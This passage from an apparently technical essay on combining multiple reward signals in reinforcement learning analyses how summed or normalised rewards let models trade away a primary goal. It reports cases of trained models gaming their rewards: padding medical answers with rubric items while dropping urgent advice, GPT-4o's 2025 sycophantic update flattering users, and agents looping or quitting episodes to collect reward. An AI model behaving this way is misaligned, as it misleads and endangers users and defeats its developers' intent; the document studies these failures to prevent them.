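$$A_{\text{pri}} A_{\text{aux}} < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}| > |A_{\text{pri}}|.$$

In words, the two objectives give an answer advantages of opposite sign, and the auxiliary advantage is larger in magnitude after weighting. The sum is still monotone, because making an answer more correct always raises its score, all else being equal. But training pushes the answer in the opposite direction from the one correctness alone would give.

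For example, a model might write four answers to a question, of which one is correct but long, one is wrong but short, and two are wrong and long. The only correct answer gets a correctness advantage of 1.5, and the others get −0.5. The only short answer gets a length advantage of 1.5, and the others get −0.5. At $\alpha = 1$, the correct answer and the short wrong answer both total 1.0, so training makes both more likely.

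Lowering $\alpha$ below 1/3 would remove the inversion here, but the threshold depends on the group. In a group of 16 answers, again with one correct and one short, the short wrong answer would have advantages of −0.25 and 3.75, so $\alpha$ would have to be below 1/15. As Yuan and colleagues say, lowering the weight makes inversions rarer but does not prevent them. It also weakens the auxiliary reward where the two objectives agree.

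### A rule that keeps the primary sign

Yuan and colleagues replace the sum with a rule that treats agreement and conflict differently:

1. Compute the primary and auxiliary advantages separately, normalising each within the group.
2. If they have the same sign, or if either is zero, add them as before.
3. If they have opposite signs, ignore the sum and shrink the primary advantage instead:

$$A = A_{\text{pri}}\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|}\right)\right]$$

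4. Subtract the group's new average and divide by its new standard deviation.

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it, so the bracket always lies between 0 and 1. A conflicting auxiliary reward can therefore reduce the primary advantage almost to zero but can't change its sign. When the conflict is slight, tanh is close to its argument, and the rule gives nearly the same result as the sum.

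The table applies the rule to the four answers with $\alpha = 1$.

| Answer | Correctness | Length | Sum | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| Wrong, short | −0.5 | 1.5 | **1.0** | −0.002 | **0.25** |
| Wrong, long (two answers) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.78 |

Bold marks where the short wrong answer has a positive advantage. Step 3 lowers its advantage to just below zero, but step 4 raises it above zero again because the group's average after step 3 is −0.25. Training therefore still makes this answer more likely, though less strongly than using the sum with the same normalisation, which gives it an advantage of 0.87.

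Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that step 4 can change signs, but they prove that an answer with a positive primary advantage always ends up above an answer with a negative one. They don't consider a sign change here an inversion, since step 4 only moves the reference point that all the answers share. The example makes that view hard to accept. On correctness alone, the short wrong answer would have had an advantage of −0.5, and it rose above the group's average only because it was short. The sign of the final advantage decides whether training makes an answer more or less likely, and their proof doesn't guarantee that this sign is preserved.

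It also doesn't cover groups in which every answer is wrong. The primary advantages in such a group are all zero, so step 2 adds the full length advantage and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers, as it does under the weighted sum. A developer can avoid this by dropping these groups.

### What a hard gate loses

The stricter alternative is a correctness gate, which ignores the other rewards until the primary reward reaches a threshold. In the example, the correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.5 and all three wrong answers get −0.5. Training therefore makes the short wrong answer less likely, and a group of only wrong answers provides no training signal. In both cases, the gate protects the primary objective better than the softer rule.

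Yuan and colleagues object that a gate discards useful information because it treats all answers that fail the threshold the same. In the example, it doesn't distinguish the short wrong answer from the long ones. How much this matters depends on the auxiliary reward. A model gains little from learning to keep its wrong answers short. But if the primary channel recorded success at a task and the auxiliary channel recorded harm to a bystander, a gate would treat harmless and harmful failures the same. The softer rule would add the two negative advantages and discourage the harmful failure more strongly.

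Yuan and colleagues also apply the rule to individual tokens when using PPO, which estimates an advantage for each token. They do this because two objectives may conflict at particular tokens even when they don't conflict over the answer as a whole. Each objective has its own trained baseline.

### Accuracy traded for brevity

In their main test, they trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer of at most 8,000 tokens earned another. The table gives averages over six sets of test problems. Length compliance is the percentage of answers within the limit.

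| Training | Accuracy | Length compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| PPO, sum | 43.6 | 76.9 |
| PPO, sign-preserving rule | 56.6 | 80.3 |
| GRPO, sum | 51.0 | 81.2 |
| GRPO, sign-preserving rule | **59.9** | **87.6** |

With the sum, both algorithms made the model less accurate than before training, even though correctness was half of the reward. Brevity improved a great deal, which compensated in the sum for the lost accuracy. Most of this compensation occurred on the hardest problems, which take the longest answers. On a 2024 competition with 30 problems, the model trained by PPO on the sum solved 7, down from 17. On 500 easier problems, its accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 85.0%.

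These figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. When Yuan and colleagues sampled five answers per problem instead, accuracy fell less. Average accuracy on a single sampled answer was 53.9% before training, 50.1% after PPO on the sum and 52.5% after GRPO on the sum. The sign-preserving rule was still the most accurate, with 59.1% under PPO and 60.0% under GRPO. But it no longer led on brevity. Its answers met the length limit 83% and 90% of the time, against 95% and 97% for the sum. With sampling, the rule gained accuracy by giving up some brevity, as a priority on correctness should, but this is a weaker result than improving both.

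For PPO, the new method also changes how the baselines are trained, but a separate comparison suggests that this change explains little of the gain. Using two baselines with the sum raised accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding the sign-preserving rule raised it further to 61.1%.

The experiment does not show that the rule beats a hard gate. Yuan and colleagues call one baseline a gating method, but the version they ran normalises each reward before summing and has no gate. It reached 50.9%, about the same as the plain sum.

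Training on a sum also doesn't always hurt the primary objective. In a second test, the model earned points for correct answers and for making few calls to outside tools. Training on the sum with GRPO raised accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7% and cut the average number of calls from 1.40 to 0.33. The new rule reached 89.9% with the same number of calls. Most of the tool calls were probably unnecessary, so the two objectives seldom conflicted.

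### Clinical answers scored by checklist

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but for open-ended questions developers often have a second language model grade the answer against a rubric. The reward is usually the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this kind of reward on medical questions, where one criterion may matter more than all the others. If thirty criteria have equal weight, telling a patient to go to an emergency department adds as much to the reward as reminding them to drink water.

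Before training anything, the study tested what the reward would encourage. It took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways, and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100, under the sum and two other rules. One rule sorts the same criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The other, called ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit.

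| Edit to the answer | Sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item from the rubric without discussing it | **+7.3** | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Rewording alone changes the reward by about 1 point. With the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowers the reward by 0.9 points, which is no larger than this noise, while naming an item from the rubric raises it by 7.3. If the two effects add, an answer that drops the advice and names one more item gains about 6 points. The gain comes from the added item and not from the missing advice, so this is compensation rather than a sign reversal.

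The needless test shows a different fault in the weighted sum. No criterion forbids the test, so the sum does not penalise it, and no choice of weights can penalise a harm that no criterion covers. The failure clauses add some of the missing criteria, which is probably why ProRubric penalises the test by 5.8 points.

### What the trained models did

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family, on each reward and measured coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on detailed rubrics similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

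| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | **54.1** | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with answers limited to half the length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. It wrote nearly 11,000 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, more than 2,000 characters came before the advice to call the emergency services.

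A tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. A missed critical criterion then counts as much as three ordinary ones, and an answer can still make up for it by adding enough material. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss.

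Grouping works because the model gains more from completing a group than from collecting easy points across the whole list. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Under the sum, meeting one more criterion always adds 0.1 to the reward. If the criteria form two groups of five, meeting the last missing criterion in a group adds 0.5, and meeting any other adds nothing. When the other four criteria in a group each hold independently with a probability of 0.5, meeting the fifth adds $0.5 \times 0.5^4 = 0.03$ on average. When they each hold with a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.33.

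Once an answer fails one of the five criteria in a group, failing the other four doesn't reduce its reward further. When the study put every criterion into a single group, about two thirds of the groups of answers sampled during training had identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. The reward is still a sum across groups of criteria, so success in one group can still offset failure in another. ProRubric's answers were three times as long as the untrained model's but less appropriate.

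The study attributes the fall in appropriateness mainly to aggregation. Earlier research by Mahmoud and colleagues blamed rubrics that leave out important failures, and one of the study's own results supports that explanation. Adding a single criterion to the sum, for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised it to 43.1. The study discounts these results because the new criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria. That is fair when judging ProRubric as a method, but the results still suggest that missing channels and compensation both contributed to the fall.

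A language model judged appropriateness. It agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure). In two other checks, judges compared pairs of medical answers without a rubric. One judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and a judge from another developer did so in 94%.

The effect varied by subject. On the same measure of appropriateness, training on the sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The study does not firmly explain the improvement in writing. One difference between the subjects is that naming an item earned far more in medical answers than in the others, so empty mentions were a much easier way to compensate there.

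### The sycophancy update of April 2025

A developer can also upset a working balance of rewards by adding another. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

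OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together reduced the influence of its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal could reward what the main one discouraged.

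A small change in weight can change which answer an agent prefers. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 3 points higher on user ratings.

| Weight on primary reward | Weight on user ratings | Flattering answer compared with frank one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | **+0.2** |

The preference flips when user ratings carry a quarter of the total weight. The primary reward penalises flattery as much as before, but the user ratings now outweigh that penalty. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither its weights nor the rule that combines the signals.

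In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert reads the episode more strongly, as the new signal overpowering the primary rewards. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. Yuan and colleagues' training runs on mathematics fit that intuition, since models trained on the sum of the rewards quickly learned to meet the length limit but didn't consistently become more accurate. OpenAI is more tentative, calling its explanation an early assessment and saying that changes to the model's memory and training data may also have contributed. Each of the changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The episode is consistent with compensation but doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

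Overall measures of quality did not reveal the problem. Results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. An average over many qualities, whether a training reward or a measure of user satisfaction, can rise while one of those qualities falls.

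OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, objects that the company never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. This is a good objection, because the promised measures would catch a sycophantic model after training but leave the incentive for sycophancy in place.

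### A reward with the wrong sign

The weights discussed so far have all been positive. Williams's fitted weights included a negative one, for sycophancy, and a programming mistake can also make a weight negative. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a mistake of this kind at OpenAI, which produced fluent text that was as bad as possible.

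They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People compared four continuations at a time and chose the best, and a reward model $r$ learned from their choices. The instructions told them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. To keep the writing natural, the full reward included a KL penalty:

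$$R = r - \beta k, \qquad k = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the text $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives to it. The average of $k$ is the KL divergence, and $\beta$ is its weight. The full reward is a weighted sum of two channels, how much people like the text and how far the model has drifted. Drift has a negative weight because it is undesirable.

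While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but that the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their description makes sense if the first flip negated all of $R$, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign.

| What training maximises | Text that people dislike | Drift from natural language | Expected result |
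|---|---|---|---|
| $r - \beta k$ (intended) | penalised | penalised | fluent, happy text |
| $-r + \beta k$ (one flip) | rewarded | rewarded | gibberish |
| $-r - \beta k$ (two flips) | rewarded | penalised | fluent text that people rate worst |

The published accounts don't include the faulty code, so this order of events is inferred from the result. Negating $r$ and the penalty once each would give the middle row, which could not have produced fluent text.

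An example shows how much the penalty's sign matters. If a model always writes the same text $y$, then $\pi(y) = 1$ and $k = -\log \rho(y)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\log \rho(y)$ is −50 for a fluent sentence and −260 for a string of random words of the same length. With one flip, drift adds 5 points to the fluent sentence's score and 26 to that of the random words. The team had scaled $r$ to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text, so this 21-point advantage far outweighs any difference in tone, and the model learns to write nonsense.

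With two flips, drift costs the fluent sentence 5 points and the random words 26, so nonsense loses by the same 21 points. Among fluent texts, the one with the lowest $r$ wins. The best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \rho(y)\, e^{-r(y)/\beta},$$

which is the formula for ordinary training with the sign of $r$ reversed. It starts from natural language and shifts probability towards whatever people rated lowest. Because of the labelling instructions, that was sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it had to continue.

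A separate experiment by Ziegler and colleagues supports the first half of this explanation. When they trained a model on a positive-sentiment score with no KL penalty, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" Removing the penalty was enough to make the text incoherent, so rewarding drift is very unlikely to have kept it coherent.

This is direct evidence that a trained model will pursue the worst-rated outcomes when its score has the wrong sign. The cause was a bug, not the designer's choice of rule, but an optimiser responds to the score in the same way in either case. The case also shows that a safeguard can make a fault elsewhere more harmful. The KL penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, so the output was offensive where it would otherwise have been meaningless.

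The people comparing continuations could have seen what the model was writing, but they had no way to stop it. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They suggest a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker halt the production line. An easier precaution would be to compute the full reward for a few texts of known quality before training starts, since the worst texts would score highest if the sign were reversed.

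## Where zero lies

The bug at OpenAI reversed the direction of a reward, which is different from changing the sign of a single score. In many trained systems, the sign of a single score carries no information. A reward model may score an answer −3 because the answer is harmful, or because all its scores for that prompt happen to be 10 points lower than they could have been. Combining rewards with a product or a norm gives the same result in both cases.

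### Scores without a natural zero

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption behind reward models, people's comparisons of answers determine only the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 0 imply an 88% chance that people will prefer the first answer. Scores of 12 and 10, or −8 and −10, imply the same chance, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish between these pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not to treat its raw score as an absolute utility.

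With a single reward model, adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change what training aims at, because the best policy under a KL penalty stays the same and GRPO removes the constant when it subtracts the group's average. The constant matters when a developer combines several reward models with a nonlinear rule.

Suppose one model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness, and two answers get (−1, −4) and (−3, −3). The table shows which answer ranks higher under each rule, with changes from the first row in bold.

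| Constant added | Answer A | Answer B | Sum | Minimum | Product | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −4) | (−3, −3) | A | B | B | B |
| 10 to both channels | (9, 6) | (7, 7) | A | B | **A** | **A** |
| 10 to the second channel | (−1, 6) | (−3, 7) | A | **A** | **A** | B |

All three rows fit the comparisons equally well, but only the sum gives the same result in each. The minimum's result stays the same only under the equal shift.

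Developers who need a zero have to choose one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses a set of reward models to decide which comparisons to collect, adds a training term that centres each model's scores around zero. Without this term, the models' scores could come to differ by arbitrary constants, which would look like disagreement about the answers. Eisenstein and colleagues use a penalty for the same purpose. If a prompt has one training pair, this penalty is smallest when the two scores are opposites, such as 1 and −1. If both answers are harmful, the less harmful one then has a positive score.

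Xiong and Singh set zero a fixed distance below the average of their baseline policy. Nash's disagreement point is also a chosen zero, but it corresponds to a real outcome, in which people fail to reach an agreement. None of the conventions for reward models identifies the point at which an answer begins to do harm. Comparisons between answers cannot supply that point, but labels on single answers, such as whether a text is toxic, could.

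### Adding a constant to every step

Because multiplying rewards can fail when some are negative, a designer may add a constant that makes every reward positive. In a multi-step task, adding $c$ to each step's reward adds $cT$ to the total, where $T$ is the number of steps. This doesn't change the ranking if every episode has the same length. If the agent can influence when the episode ends, a positive constant gives it an incentive to continue, and a negative constant gives it an incentive to stop.

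Suppose a robot has at most three steps to reach a door. It can fall over at once, which ends the episode with a reward of −2. It can walk straight to the door and receive rewards of −1 and 2, or it can wander for a step first and receive −1, −1 and 2. Bold marks the highest total in each column.

| Behaviour | Steps | Original total | 2 added per step | 4 subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
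| Fall over | 1 | −2 | 0 | **−6** |
| Walk straight | 2 | **1** | 5 | −7 |
| Wander first | 3 | 0 | **6** | −12 |

The robot walks straight to the door only if the constant lies between −3 and 1. The robot wanders if the constant is above that range and falls over on purpose if the constant is below it.

The designer can correct the shift by also adding the constant for unused steps. With 2 added per step, falling over scores 4, walking straight 7 and wandering 6. Every total has risen by 6, so the original order is restored. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates this to a well-known theorem about *potential-based shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. A constant shift of $c$ is the special case in which $\Phi = c/(\gamma - 1)$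 everywhere.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such shaping never changes which policies are best. For tasks that end, the proof needs a further condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual one, that $\Phi$ is zero in every terminal state. A constant shift breaks this condition. Setting $\Phi$ to zero in terminal states restores it, but changes the bonus on the last step from $c$ to $c/(1-\gamma)$, as if the agent went on receiving $c$ forever.

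Even when all episodes have the same length, shifting every reward by the same constant can disrupt learning. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect a simulated network in 100-step episodes. An agent received $1-c$ for each step on which the attacker controlled no machines and $-c$ for any other step, with $c$ between −0.5 and 1.5. The best policy is the same for every $c$, but at first the choice of $c$ greatly affected performance.

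Bates and colleagues traced the problem to a common implementation of PPO, in which the policy and the part of the system that estimates future reward share a limit on the size of their updates. Adding a constant to the rewards made those estimates badly wrong at the start, and correcting them used up most of the limit. After the researchers gave each part its own limit and adjusted some settings, 249 of 250 runs found the best defence in the simplest version of the task. So a constant that is harmless in theory can determine whether a standard program learns anything. Some designers use this effect on purpose. *Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trains robots to fall softly, adds a positive constant to the reward at every step so that the agent receives positive rewards from the start.

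### Imitators that loop or give up

In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) documented the effect in trained agents. They studied a kind of imitation learning in which a second model, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from an expert rather than the agent. Two common rewards for the agent are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Both rise with $D$, so they rank the actions at any single step in the same order.

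In a world with three states, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the always-positive formula, the first move earns about 0.3, the second earns 0.477, and moving back from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing. At a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert earns 0.77. An agent that goes back to state 1 once and repeats the first move before going on to the goal earns 1.06, so looping earns more than perfect imitation.

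The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. The arm failed completely when trained on the always-positive reward with 600 human demonstrations. But the bias helped on a task where lasting longer is good. Kostrikov and colleagues gave a one-legged hopping robot a discriminator that always returned 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the robot learned to score about 1,000 points, a third of the expert's result.

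A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can take either sign. Early in training it is mostly negative because the discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent, so agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. In all three formulas, whatever follows the end of an episode is implicitly worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues let the system learn that value from the demonstrations, and the arm then quickly learned both tasks.

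*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) derives the equivalent result for an idealised agent. If death is a state with zero reward, the agent seeks it when its rewards are negative and avoids it when they are positive. Clipping reward at zero in Legged Gym removes the motive to fall over for the same reason.

### A new zero for every prompt

GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline, so the zero point differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model gives eight harmful answers to one question, with scores of −10, −9, −9, −8, −8, −7, −7 and −6. The average is −8. The answer that scored −6 gets an advantage of 1.53 and the two that scored −7 get 0.76 each, so training makes three harmful answers more likely. If the answers to another question all score 16 points higher, from 6 to 10, the answer that scored 6 gets an advantage of −1.53 and becomes less likely.

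Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often failures get a positive advantage in *CoRPO*. They trained a language model to rate two solutions to a problem. It received a reward of 0.5 or 1 for rating the correct one higher and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one example, the model rated the wrong solution higher and received −1. The group's average was −1.125, so the error got an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of all outputs were failures with a positive advantage.

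Subtracting the group's average reward is often reasonable. If the model can only give harmful answers to a question, moving probability from the worst of them to the mildest reduces harm. The subtraction also doesn't change what training maximises in the long run. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the average is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each answer with the average of the others, and that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step that changes the objective. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the group's average is also a better zero than the reward model's own, because subtracting it cancels the arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt.

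But with a moving zero, the advantages don't show whether a group's answers were all harmful or all good. They also add up to zero. If every possible answer had its own adjustable score, an update from the eight harmful answers would therefore leave the score of an untried refusal unchanged. With a fixed zero, all eight advantages would be negative, so the update would push all eight answers down and make every other answer more likely, including the refusal.

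When all the answers are equally bad, the model learns nothing. If answers are either harmless or harmful and the model gives a harmless one with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has no variation with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With eight answers and $p = 0.01$, that is 92% of groups. The model therefore gets the least correction on the questions where it is almost always harmful.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the harm. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If only one recommendation in a group succeeds, it gets the same advantage whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. One model's training diverged under this scheme. Another trained normally once the developers also controlled the length of its lists, so the formula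 describes a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

Garg and colleagues restore a fixed zero when the group does badly. Their baseline is the higher of the group's average and a correctness threshold. With a threshold of 0, the error in their example gets −1 instead of +0.125. After training on code, the model rated fewer code problems correctly than with GRPO (65.5% against 67.1%) but more mathematics problems (61.7% against 60.2%). After training on mathematics, it did worse on mathematics (61.5% against 63.0%) and about the same on code. They emphasise the better transfer to the other subject, but differences of one or two points are modest evidence for it.

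The fixed threshold also requires a score whose zero is meaningful. In the paper's task, the sign of the reward showed whether the model had preferred the correct solution. The raw scores of a reward model trained on comparisons include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the effect of the same threshold would depend on that constant.

### Normalising before or after adding

With several rewards, a developer must also decide whether to normalise their sum or each one separately. Let $N_g$ be GRPO's normalisation within a group of answers to one prompt, and $N_b$ the same calculation over a whole batch of prompts. Three methods then differ as follows:

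$$\text{GRPO:}\quad A_i = N_g\Big(\sum_k w_k r_{ik}\Big)$$

$$\text{GDPO:}\quad A_i = N_b\Big(\sum_k w_k N_g(r_{ik})\Big)$$

$$\text{WAS-PO:}\quad A_i = N_b\Big(\sum_k v_k N_b(r_{ik})\Big), \qquad v = C^{-1/2}w$$

Here $r_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s reward in channel $k$, $w_k$ is the channel's weight, and $C$ is the matrix of correlations between the rewards. Liu and colleagues introduced GDPO in January 2026. WAS-PO (*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*), from November 2026, addresses the double counting of shared variation when two rewards that rise and fall together are added. Multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$, called *whitening*, removes the correlation before the weights apply.

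Whitening can make a weight negative. If the two weights are $a$ and $b$, with $a > b > 0$, the lighter reward gets a negative weight exactly when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. With equal weights no reversal occurs.

The next table applies the three methods to a group of eight answers, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.3 on safety. The batch contains only this group, to keep the arithmetic short.

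| Answers | Correctness | Safety | GRPO | GDPO | WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct and harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| One correct and harmful | 1 | −10 | −0.55 | **0.36** | **1.07** |
| Three wrong and harmful | 0 | −10 | −1.05 | −1.19 | −1.19 |

Bold type shows where training makes a harmful answer more likely. Under GRPO, harm subtracts 3 points and correctness adds 1, so the correct but harmful answer ends up below average. Under GDPO, harm subtracts 0.56 and correctness adds 1.93, however severe the harm. The developer could keep correctness from making up for harm by giving safety a larger weight.

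Under WAS-PO, the correlation of 0.77 is above the threshold, and the weights become 1.23 and −0.25. The harmful answer now scores higher than equally correct harmless ones. This is a sign reversal, even though the method's stated weights are all positive.

Normalising each channel before multiplying would be even worse, because it creates negative values even where every raw reward was positive. In the example, the three wrong and harmful answers are below average in both channels, so their two negative values multiply to 1.13, while the correct and harmless answers reach only 0.68.

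The two newer methods also differ in where they put zero. GDPO's values already average zero within each group, so its final step over the batch changes only their scale. WAS-PO measures every answer against the whole batch, so eight equally harmful answers to one prompt all get negative advantages if the model did better on other prompts. GRPO and GDPO give no training signal in that case. WAS-PO's approach suits rewards that mean the same thing for every prompt, such as a check by a program, but with a reward model trained on comparisons, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would no longer cancel out.

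### What the trained models did

Liu and colleagues found that GDPO fairly consistently outperformed GRPO. On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO omitted the division by the standard deviation, the model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

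A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics earned one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. It solved 55.4% of competition problems before training, 53.1% after training with GDPO, and 50.2% after training with GRPO, so both methods gave up some accuracy for brevity. Halving the weight on brevity hardly changed how many answers ran over the limit. Like the priority inversions that Yuan and colleagues describe, this result shows that a weight can have little control over the outcome once rewards are normalised.

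Other researchers have had less uniform results. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) report in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* that GDPO raised accuracy on questions about images by 2% on average over GRPO. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, which again tested tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO did no better than GRPO on new problems with two or four rewards. With three rewards, GDPO's average accuracy was 0.446 and GRPO's was 0.397, but GRPO's results varied widely between runs.

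WAS-PO earned more training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by just under 4%. It was not more accurate on new problems. With three rewards, its accuracy was 0.438 against GDPO's 0.446, a difference within the noise, and with four it was about 0.03 lower than GDPO's. With two rewards, WAS-PO also earned less during training. The methods differ in both the whitening and the batch-wide zero, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

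One experiment did produce the predicted reversal. The model was trained on school mathematics problems, with a reward weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for stating it in a set format. The format reward counted only if the answer was right, so early in training the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98. At that correlation, the whitened weights are 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. Between steps 10 and 500, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The model had learned to give correct answers in the wrong format, because those earned the largest advantages. When the model was trained with GDPO instead, both rewards rose.

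The reversal continued after the correlation that caused it had fallen. By step 50 the correlation in new batches was about 0.41, below the threshold of 0.55, but the method uses a slow moving average, which would normally have stayed above the threshold until at least step 58. By then the format reward had already fallen below 0.28. In some of the tool-calling runs, the correlation between two rewards came close to 1 without a similar collapse. The reward at risk in those runs was for length, and it varied only between 0.61 and 0.76 among answers that earned it, so the model had little to gain by lowering it. In the mathematics task, by contrast, the model could abandon the format entirely without losing accuracy. A developer could guard against this by replacing negative whitened weights with zero, or by merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, but nobody has yet tested whether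 replacing the weights works in training.

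## Transforms, constraints and priority orders

A plain sum counts every harm, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. A designer can make severe harm harder to outweigh by applying a curve to each channel before adding. Other methods keep harm out of the sum, either by setting a limit on it or by ranking options on harm first and everything else second.

### Bending each channel before adding

Suppose the score is $S = \sum_i f(x_i)$, where $f$ always rises and is concave, meaning that its slope falls as $x$ grows. The derivative in each channel, $f'(x_i)$, is positive everywhere, so the score has no sign reversal and no flat region. Each further unit of harm lowers the score by more than the last, and each further unit of gain raises it by less.

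An early rule of this kind is MORE (multi-objective reward exponential), which uses $f(x) = -e^{-x}$. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, proposed SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), which treats gains and losses differently:

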